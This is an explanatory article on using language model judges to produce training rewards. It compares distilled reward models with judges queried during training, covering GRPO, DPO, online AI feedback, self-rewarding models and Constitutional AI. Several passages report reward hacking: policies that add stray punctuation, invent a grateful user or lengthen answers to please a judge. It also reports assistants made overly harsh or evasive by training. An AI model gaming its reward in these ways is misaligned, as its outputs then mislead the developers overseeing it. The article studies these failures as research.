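# Language model judges as reward: asking the judge during training or training a reward model on its labels

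## How a language model's judgment becomes a training reward

A language model judge is a language model that rates a response to a prompt or picks the better of two responses. Developers use judges to train other language models by turning each judgment into a reward, which is a number attached to a response. Training then makes high-reward responses more likely. Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. No such program exists for judging whether a summary is good or a reply is tactful, so the reward has to come from people or from a model used in their place.

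A judge can supply the reward in two ways. It can label pairs of responses before training begins, so that a second model learns from those labels to output a score. This distilled reward model then replaces the judge during training. Alternatively, developers can query the judge itself on new responses during training. A prompted judge is one that developers use without further training and steer only through its instructions.

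### The policy and two ways of training it

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards) for any rule that chooses an action in a given situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward is usually zero until the response ends. A single score therefore has to cover the whole response, so if a judge marks a long answer down for one false sentence, the score doesn't show which sentence was false.

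Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model before reinforcement learning began. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for quality, and a policy trained to maximize it without constraint may produce bad text that scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking when the training reward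 rises while quality, measured independently, stalls or falls. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports what may be a mild case from experiments at Google. Summaries from the trained policies often ended in unnecessary full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before human raters saw the text.

The algorithm also has to decide how strongly to reinforce each response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, does this by comparing a response with its siblings. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often about eight according to Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and response $j$ with reward $R_j$ receives the advantage

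$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Under this formula, a harsh judge and a lenient one produce identical advantages if their scores differ only by a constant. If the judge gives every response in the group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the spread of the scores can also amplify noise. If three responses score 7 and a fourth scores 10, the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the fourth. They would be exactly the same if the fourth had scored 7.1, so a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be noise in the judge, can push the policy as hard as a difference of three points. Murphy notes that dividing by a small spread can make training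 unstable, and that one variant of GRPO drops the denominator.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) belongs to the other family of methods and dispenses with scores. It needs only pairs of responses in which one, $y_w$, beat the other, $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the derivation, which starts from the objective above. The policy that maximizes it has the form

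$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and hopeless to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The difference is all that the usual model of preferences requires. That model, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Substituting the expression for the reward yields a loss that contains no reward at all:

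$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Minimizing it raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

DPO can be offline or online. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, whose responses may come from other models. Online DPO samples two new responses from the policy at each step, gets a label for which is better, and applies the same loss to the new pair. Responses sampled from the current policy are called on-policy, and GRPO always uses them, whichever scorer supplies the reward. Online AI feedback (OAIF) is online DPO with a prompted judge picking the better response. Offline DPO on a judge's labels fits the two designs less neatly, because the judge labels the pairs before training but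 no reward model is trained on those labels.

### One prompt through both designs

The example below starts with a Reddit post about a quarrel between flatmates and two candidate summaries of it, A and B. Its steps follow the procedures of Lee and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

In the first design, the judge receives instructions, the post, the two summaries, and a closing line that asks which summary is better. The researchers take the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", rather than a written answer, and rescale them to sum to one. They repeat this with the summaries in reverse order and average the results. If summary A gets 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

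The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It scores each summary separately, and its training compares $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ with the label. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, which for a label of 0.6 means a gap of about 0.41 between the scores. The soft label therefore conveys how confident the judge was, whereas a label that only said "A wins" would push the gap wider without limit. After training on a large set of pairs (the summarization dataset that Lee and colleagues used has 92,000), the reward model can score summaries that the judge never labeled. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a new summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and the score is used to update the policy without querying the judge again.

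The second design begins where the first one ends, with a new summary from the policy. This time the judge reads it. Its instructions ask for a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers again take probabilities instead of a written answer. If the judge puts 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, the score is the weighted average,

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)=7.1,$$

which becomes roughly 0.36 after rescaling to run from −1 to 1. That is the reward. The weighted average makes exact ties rarer than whole-number scores would, which is useful given what ties do to GRPO. In this design summaries A and B play no part: there is no stock of labelled pairs, and every response that the judge reads is on-policy.

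Two designs lie between these. The first is a trained judge, a language model that developers fine-tune to judge but that still gives its verdict as text. A reasoning judge, whether prompted or trained, writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Murphy calls such models generative reward models and gives the example of one that notes that a response is helpful but contains a factual error, then scores it 0.3. The second design is a mixture, in which a scorer that needs little compute handles most responses and a judge that needs much more handles some.

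| Design | What learns | What runs at each training step | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled reward model | The reward model, from the judge's labels; then the policy | The policy writes; the reward model outputs a score | The labels and, once trained, the reward model |
| Prompted judge | The policy only | The policy writes; the judge scores or compares the responses | The judge's weights, and its instructions unless someone rewrites them |
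| Trained reasoning judge | The judge, on examples of judging; then the policy | The policy writes; the judge writes its reasoning and a verdict | The judge's weights after its own training |
| Mixture | The policy and, usually, the cheap scorer | The policy writes; the cheap scorer rates most responses and the judge some of them | The expensive judge; in some versions the cheap scorer too |

Writers don't use the names in the table consistently. The standard form of RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is the method in the first row, but Murphy uses the term for the methods in both of the first two rows. Yang and colleagues class specially trained evaluators, such as Prometheus, as judges, but in the same sentence describe them as effectively learned reward models. Prometheus scores responses against a rubric (a written list of criteria). The form of the output is a more useful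 way to tell the two apart, since a distilled reward model returns only a number, while a trained judge still returns text.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores one response, while a pairwise judge chooses the better of two. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, which a pointwise judge provides directly, and DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A reward model distilled from pairwise verdicts gives pointwise scores, so its scores can be used in reinforcement learning. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. This doesn't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the group's mean score from each score.

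A pairwise judge can also supply rewards for GRPO directly, for instance by rewarding each response with the share of comparisons it wins within its group. The number of queries grows quickly with group size. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 queries, while a pointwise judge needs only eight. But the pairwise judge's task is easier, because it doesn't have to keep the meaning of a score of 7 consistent from one prompt to the next.

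Pairwise judging introduces position bias, a preference for a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this bias by showing each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counting how often the judge chose the same position both times. They tested three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The largest chose the same position for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the smallest model did slightly worse than chance. When the largest model chose the same position both times, it was nearly always the first, while the two smaller models favoured the second.

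The remedy, as in the worked example, is to ask the judge in both orders and average the two scores. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes second, A receives 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Averaging helps by replacing a false preference with a tie, but the tie doesn't show which summary is better, and asking in both orders doubles the number of queries (to 56 for the group of eight).

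Pointwise judges do not have this problem, but they can still favour long answers or miss errors in factually complex ones. Yang and colleagues list both weaknesses for judges in general, and reordering the answers fixes neither. Larger judges seem to do better on the whole. On summarization, the three PaLM 2 judges matched human preferences 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time, from largest to smallest. Lee and colleagues compare the largest judge's figure with an earlier estimate that human raters agree with one another on 73–77% of such pairs. However, they kept only pairs on which the human preference was confident, which probably inflates the judges' figures.

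### Origins of the two designs and the points in dispute

Reward models are older than language model judges. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement learning systems on human comparisons, and by 2020 Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues had applied the method to language models, with early success in summarization. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI labels, training a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences as part of Constitutional AI. In the same year, Kwon and colleagues, in *Reward Design with Language Models*, prompted a language model for the reward instead of training a reward model. Lee and colleagues then tried both methods in one study, calling the first "distilled RLAIF" and the second "direct RLAIF" (d-RLAIF).

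Researchers have since disagreed on six points. The first is which design yields the better policy. The second is fidelity, or how closely a distilled reward model reproduces the verdicts of the judge that labeled its training data. The third is staleness, the accuracy a fixed reward model may lose as the policy's responses come to differ from those in its training data. It is unclear how large this loss is in practice. The fourth is which kind of scorer fails sooner under training, since the policy may learn to exploit weaknesses in either. The fifth is how easily developers can change the objective, which requires rewriting the instructions for a judge, or collecting new labels and training again for a reward model. The sixth is the cost of running a large judge on every response, compared with the cost of labeling data and training a reward model before it can score anything.

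## The case for asking the judge during training

Most researchers who query the judge during training object that the usual reward model stops learning before the policy starts training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the conference version of their 2023 paper, warn that such a model can become "stale". Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, doubt that the reward model's assessments will generalize as the policy's output changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, call the frozen reward model a bottleneck because its quality limits what the policy can learn. All three groups conclude that a language model should judge the policy's recent responses, but their training loops differ.

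Asking the judge during training has since become common. Yang and colleagues list the directly prompted judge as one of three standard sources of reward, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work that converts a judge's verdicts directly into rewards for GRPO.

### Direct RLAIF: a score for every response

In d-RLAIF the judge scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. For summaries, Lee and colleagues tell the judge that it is an expert rater and ask it for a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". The Reddit post and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:". As in the flatmates example, they then read off the probability of each score.

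Those probabilities needn't add up to one, because the judge may put some weight on tokens that aren't scores. Suppose it gives 0.18 to 6, 0.45 to 7 and 0.27 to 8, and the remaining 0.10 goes to stray words. Dividing by 0.90 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the probabilities behind the weighted score of 7.1 in that example. If the rescaling that follows is linear, the reward is

$$r=\frac{2(7.1-1)}{9}-1\approx 0.36.$$

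From here on, training runs as it would with a reward model. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO. A second network learns to predict the reward, and the policy learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. If the second network predicted 0.30 for this summary, a reward of 0.36 makes the policy slightly more likely to produce it.

The weighted score keeps distinctions that a single written score would lose. Suppose the judge gives another summary probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on the same three scores. The most likely score is 7 for both summaries, but the weighted scores are 7.1 and 7.3. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely score maps different distributions onto the same number and discards the judge's uncertainty. In the experiments in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*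 (2025), the mean of the judge's distribution beat the most likely score whether the judge rated one response, a pair or a list. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons before scoring, because it then tends to put nearly all its probability on one score.

The choice of a scale from 1 to 10 has less support. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better, but the best range of scores varied by judge and dataset.

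Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge in these experiments to save compute. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy had the same weights. Human raters still preferred the trained policy to its starting point in 66% of comparisons, so a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy to be useful.

### Online AI feedback: a choice between two responses

Guo and colleagues keep DPO and change where its pairs come from. In OAIF, each training step has four parts:

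1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge which response is better, once in each order, and average the two results.
3. Label the response with the higher average $y_w$ and the other $y_l$.
4. Compute the DPO loss on this pair, with the policy's starting point as the reference model, and update the policy.

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios in the DPO loss are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$, whichever response the judge preferred. The update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The slightly changed policy then generates the next pair.

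The policy's parameters determine which responses it writes, and therefore what the judge reads, and they also appear in the loss. A full derivative would account for both, but sampling a token is a discrete choice, and one can't differentiate through it in the ordinary way. Guo and colleagues treat the labelled pair as fixed data and pass the gradient through the loss alone, not through the sampling or the judging. This keeps the simplicity of offline DPO and allows any language model to be the judge, including one much larger than the policy. In most of their experiments, the largest PaLM 2 model judged responses from the smallest. The method also works with other losses that learn from pairs, and they tried two besides DPO.

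OAIF does discard some of the judge's information, since an average of 0.51 and an average of 0.99 produce the same label. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Direct Advantage Regression* and prefer scores, as in d-RLAIF. They tested both methods with ten judges, measuring agreement with human preferences. For every judge and every task with usable results, scoring the two responses separately and taking the higher score matched the human choice more often than asking the judge to compare them. GPT-4 agreed with people on 76.1% of summary pairs when it scored the summaries and on 72.9% when it compared them.

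This is surprising, since comparing two responses looks like the easier task. GPT-4's figures for scoring and comparison were almost equal on helpfulness (73.8% and 73.7%) but far apart on harmlessness (79.1% and 55.6%), which suggests that something specific went wrong with the harmlessness comparisons. In training, reinforcement learning on scores needed a third to a fifth as many judgments as DPO and similar methods needed on comparisons, although one of the reinforcement learning algorithms produced worse policies than online DPO.

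### Self-rewarding models: the policy as its own judge

In d-RLAIF and OAIF, the judge's weights never change. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, so they used one model as both.

They began by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a response, a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the responses as human annotators had. The fine-tuned model, M1, wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The scoring prompt told M1 to add up to five points, one at a time, starting with relevance and ending with expert quality. The researchers paired the best and worst responses to each prompt unless their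 scores tied. They then trained M1 with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs to produce M2. M2 wrote and scored the responses for the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

The timing also differs from OAIF's. OAIF collects new pairs at every step, whereas M2 learned throughout its round from responses that M1 had written beforehand. Yuan and colleagues point out that this takes less compute than querying a judge inside the reinforcement learning loop. However, the responses become increasingly out of date during each round and are not replaced until the next one.

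The model did become a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% for M1 to 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3, although neither round added examples of judging. But most of the improvement came from the original judging examples, which had been filtered using human rankings and raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

The responses also improved, as judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares each model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 20.4% for M3. Over the same rounds, the average response more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement, and that they had not established whether reward hacking can occur in their setup. In a small evaluation in which the researchers rated responses blind, they also found an improvement. Performance on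 mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. The researchers ran only three rounds, and they expect the improvement to level off eventually.

Guo and colleagues consider self-judging promising but object that it ties the judge to the policy's size, and a larger judge gave better results in their experiments. A model that misses an error when it judges may also keep making it when it writes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) derives guarantees only for a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to a response, $r_t(y|x)=\log\pi_t(y|x)$. This reward favours the responses the model is already most likely to produce. It involves no written criteria, so the guarantees don't carry over directly to a model that scores itself against a list of them.

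### The arguments and what they assume

One argument for querying the judge directly is that it avoids losing information when a reward model is trained to imitate the judge from a limited set of verdicts. Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation, and suggest that skipping it partly explains why raters preferred d-RLAIF's summaries to those from a policy trained with a reward model distilled from a judge of the same size. This assumes that what the reward model fails to copy is useful information about quality, not noise in the judge's verdicts. The two methods also used the judge differently. It compared pairs of summaries to produce labels for the reward model, but scored summaries one at a time in d-RLAIF. If He and colleagues are right that judges are more accurate when they score, part of d-RLAIF's advantage may come from scoring rather than from skipping distillation.

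Asking the judge during training also means that the reward does not depend on a fixed set of old labelled responses. Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between such a set and the policy being trained. The first exists before training begins and arises when the responses come from a different model. The second develops as the policy changes during training. They demonstrate only the first directly, by showing that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probabilities to text from PaLM 2 S than to its own. Both mismatches can affect a reward model trained on a fixed set. Developers could keep retraining it on the policy's latest responses, but Lee and colleagues consider that too slow to be attractive.

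This argument depends heavily on the judge remaining accurate on responses that the policy learned to write to get high ratings from it, and nothing guarantees that it will. The judge also learned from a particular body of text, and its instructions cover only the faults that their author thought of. Guo and colleagues encountered this problem early on, when their policy began to continue the conversation after its answer, adding a turn in which an imaginary user thanked it for being so helpful. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct, even with the right answer in the prompt, and so mislead the policy during training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate graphical interfaces, still describes keeping a judge robust under sustained training as an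 open challenge.

Guo and colleagues note that good responses are harder to tell apart than poor ones, and that their results for small policies may not hold for larger ones. A judge could therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, even though its weights stay the same, and this would look much like staleness in a reward model.

A third advantage is that developers can change the objective by editing the judge's prompt. Guo and colleagues dealt with the imaginary grateful user by adding a sentence that told the judge to treat responses containing one as unhelpful. They also shortened the policy's answers by prompting the judge to favour brevity. With a reward model, either change would normally have required relabelling pairs and retraining.

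For this to work, the judge has to apply the new instruction as its author intended, and the new wording mustn't change its other judgments. Judges can be very sensitive to wording. Before any self-rewarding rounds, Yuan and colleagues tried two versions of a five-point scale on the same model. One added a point for each criterion the response met, and the other described five grades to choose from. The judge agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with the additive version and 26.6% with the grades. The second figure may be so far below one half because tied scores counted as errors, but a policy trained on that judge would have received a poor signal either way.

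A prompt that makes the judge more accurate may not produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons without being consistently more accurate, probably because they produced fewer ties and so gave GRPO more differences to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers kept the criteria fixed and varied only whether the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all. Policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the critique came after the verdict. Rewriting a judge's prompt takes minutes, but these results suggest that developers may have to train a policy to find out what effect the new prompt has.

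Finally, querying the judge directly removes the need to label pairs and train a reward model, which Lee and colleagues call time-consuming. That saves effort only if the judge is good enough without its own training and uses little enough compute to run throughout. Yuan and colleagues' model needed its examples of judging to get from 65.1% to 78.7%. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) illustrates how much compute a judge can use. It describes training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan research experiments, with the larger Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Opus could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning before giving its verdict. The researchers treat training directly on Opus's scores as the best performance they could hope for, but consider it impractical for training language models. Developers who want to query the judge directly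 may have to use a weaker one, as Lee and colleagues did.

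## The case for training a reward model on the judge's labels

Training a reward model on the judge's labels saves compute, because the judge only has to label a fixed set of pairs and a small model then scores responses during training. Developers can therefore use a strong judge that would be far too slow to query at every training step. The reward model may also smooth out some of the judge's mistakes and give different scores to responses that the judge would tie.

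### From labels to scores

The standard pipeline starts with pairs of responses to the same prompts, often sampled from the model that will become the policy. The label is the judge's probabilities for the two answers, averaged over both orders of the responses. To have the judge reason first, Lee and colleagues prompt it twice. They ask it to explain which summary is better, then repeat the question with that explanation added and record the probabilities.

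The reward model gives each response its own score, $r_A$ or $r_B$. A softmax turns the two scores into a predicted probability $q$ that A is better, and training minimizes the cross-entropy between $q$ and the judge's label $p$:

$$q=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

In the flatmates example, the label was 0.6 for summary A and 0.4 for summary B. Suppose a partly trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.9. Its predicted preference for A is $\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.574$, and the loss is about 0.674. The lowest possible loss for this label is 0.673, which the model would reach by predicting exactly 0.6. The minimum isn't zero because the judge's label gives some probability to each summary.

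The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $r_A-r_B$ is $q-p$, which is about −0.026 here, so the update widens the gap only slightly. If the researchers had rounded the label to 1 for A and 0 for B, the derivative would have been −0.426, and the push to widen the gap would have been more than sixteen times as strong.

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models until the loss and accuracy levelled off, which took two or three passes through the data. They then froze the reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it.

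### Constitutional AI's preference model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this design to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles about harmful behaviour, had a model criticize and revise its own responses in line with them, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts intended to provoke harmful behaviour. They gave a separate language model the conversation, both responses and one randomly chosen principle, and used its probabilities for the two options as the soft label.

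"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and a judge's labels for harmlessness. It trained one reward model, which it calls a preference model, on both sets, so that a single score covered both aims. People can't rate every response while a policy trains, but a reward model can learn from their stored judgments, so a prompted judge can't fully replace it. Developers could add a prompted judge's harmlessness score to the score of a reward model trained on human labels, but they would then be running both a judge and a reward model during training.

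Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of that advantage may come from the older human labels, which had probably rewarded evasive answers, whereas the crowdworkers in the new comparison were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Bai and colleagues also found that too much training against the preference model made the assistant overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

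Combining human and AI labels doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues combined them for summarization, using both kinds for the same aim. Raters preferred the resulting policy to its starting point in 71% of comparisons, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What a single round of labelling makes affordable

With Lee and colleagues' summarization data, labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 queries. Their policies trained for eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, so scoring one summary per post on each pass with a judge would take about 935,000 queries, and as many again for the next training run. Lee and colleagues, who used the largest PaLM 2 model for their labels, argue that even a very large labelling judge need not be prohibitively expensive, because it isn't queried during reinforcement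 learning.

Raters preferred the trained policy to its starting point in 71% of comparisons when the largest model provided the labels and in 68% when the smallest did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smallest model's labels matched human preferences much less often, so in this experiment much more accurate labels improved the policy only modestly, if at all.

Developers can also use the compute they save to have the judge reason before it answers. With detailed instructions and reasoning, the largest judge's agreement with human preferences on summaries rose from 76.1% to 78.0%. But Bai and colleagues found that the judge usually names the better option in its reasoning, so the probabilities it then gives as soft labels are close to 0 or 1. Policies trained with these labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better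 results.

When clamping turns nearly every label into 0.4 or 0.6, the reward model learns which response won but very little about how clearly it won. A label of 0.99 trains the model toward a gap of about 4.6 between the two scores, while a clamped label of 0.6 trains it toward a gap of 0.41. When the judge answered without reasoning, Bai and colleagues could use its probabilities unclamped, and these soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options given 70% were right about 70% of the time.

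A third use for the saved compute is to ask the judge the same question several times. Bai and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five samples of reasoning and saw a small improvement on a test of 438 comparisons. But Lee and colleagues found that averaging over 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement with human preferences from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the worst results when the sampling was most random. They suspect that sampled explanations are worse than the one the judge produces when it always takes the most likely token. Four samples did about as well as 16, which suggests that most of the remaining errors recurred across explanations.

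### Random errors and systematic errors

A reward model can average out some of the judge's errors without repeated queries about the same pair, because it learns from many similar pairs. Suppose that in some pairs one summary leaves out the main point of the post, and that the judge picks the better summary 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise. A judge comparing such pairs during training would get 30% of them wrong. A reward model trained on thousands of these labels can learn that the judge usually prefers the complete summary, and so score complete summaries about 0.85 higher. It would then rank nearly all such pairs correctly.

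Neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels, but a reward model is likely to learn an error that consistently points in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws this distinction for human raters. If the judge picks the longer summary 70% of the time whatever its content, the reward model learns to prefer length too, and collecting more labels with the same bias doesn't remove the error.

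In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models tolerate random errors by corrupting a dataset of graded preferences. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, from 84.3% to 75.7%, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 72.2%. Random errors therefore reduced accuracy, though by less than their share of the labels might suggest. However, the labels did not come from an AI judge, and the experiments did not test systematic errors.

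Lee and colleagues' results are mixed on whether averaging helps with AI labels. The smallest PaLM 2 judge agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, while a reward model trained on its labels agreed on 66.4%. The largest judge agreed on 78.0%, but its reward model agreed on only 74.2%. The figures for judges and reward models come from different sets of pairs, so neither gap isolates the effect of averaging.

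*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) is more pessimistic. It warns that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns in noisy labels, which the policy can then exploit. One of its examples is a judge that favours wordy but factually wrong responses. This error is closer to systematic than random, so it doesn't show that averaging fails to remove random errors, but it does suggest that much of the error in real labels is a kind that averaging won't remove.

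Developers can make some systematic errors behave more like random ones by varying the principle or the judge used to produce the labels. Bai and colleagues drew a new principle for each comparison and found that this made the preference model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. *BiasGRPO* (2026) describes a small reward model for social bias trained on labels from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet in rotation. If only one of the three has a particular quirk, about two thirds of the labels are free of it. Rotation doesn't remove a bias that all three share, and *BiasGRPO* acknowledges inherited bias as a risk.

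Those who prefer to query the judge during training can reply that policy training averages errors too. Each update combines the rewards of many responses, so random errors in the judge's scores partly cancel, although they still make the updates noisier. Developers can also combine several judges, which *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) recommends to reduce noise in the reward without a stronger model. But during training, every additional judge has to read every response.

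### When every response gets the same score

A reward model's scores are continuous, so they rarely tie exactly. Ties happen more often when a judge writes a score on a short scale. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens in GRPO if the judge gives a whole group the same score.

TraceLift trains a policy to write reasoning that a second, frozen model uses to solve a math or coding problem. Half of the reward depends on whether the frozen model succeeds. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the frozen model's success rate.

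Let $q_i$ be the frozen model's chance of success with the reasoning in response $i$, and $q_0$ its chance without any reasoning. If a judge supplies the quality score and gives every response the same value $c$, the expected reward is

$$R_i=\tfrac12 q_i+\tfrac12 c\,(q_i-q_0)=\tfrac12(1+c)\,q_i-\tfrac12 c\,q_0.$$

The last term and the positive factor $\tfrac12(1+c)$ are the same for every response to the prompt, so neither affects the advantages. The responses are therefore ranked by $q_i$ alone, as they would be without a judge.

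The table shows this for a group of four responses, with invented numbers, expected rewards and $q_0=0.4$.

| Response | Chance of success | Advantage without a judge | Advantage if the judge scores all four 1.0 | Reward model's score | Advantage with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
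| 4 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0.5 | −1.51 |

Responses 2 and 3 help the frozen model equally, but suppose response 3 contains a faulty step. Training with the judge reinforces both equally, while training with the reward model reinforces response 2 and slightly discourages response 3.

Han and colleagues found that a prompted judge came close to this extreme, giving the top score to 95.5% of responses, and that their trained reward model led to a better policy. However, the prompted judge was a model with 7 billion parameters and no training as a judge. The reward model was trained on sets of reasoning attempts at the same problem, with an error planted in all but one attempt per set, and the judge that labelled them had access to the correct answer. The proof applies to any scorer whose scores don't vary within a group. A reward model trained only on the scores of a judge that rates everything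 10 would have no differences to learn from.

One way to break ties is to use the judge's expected score, as d-RLAIF does. Suppose that 10 is the judge's most likely score for all four responses, but the expected scores are 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 and 9.4. If these scores are the whole reward, GRPO turns them into advantages of about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. This restores the ranking if the small differences reflect quality, but otherwise it amplifies noise. Han and colleagues used the judge's written score, so their experiment doesn't test this method. Expected scores also help less with judges that reason before scoring.

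### Testing and reusing a frozen reward model

Developers can test a reward model before they train a policy with it. Han and colleagues checked theirs on 299 held-out mathematics problems, each with one sound piece of reasoning and several versions containing a planted error. The reward model scored the sound version above the flawed one in 99.2% of pairs. It did worst on small arithmetic slips, at 97.8%, so such a test can show which faults a reward model is most likely to miss.

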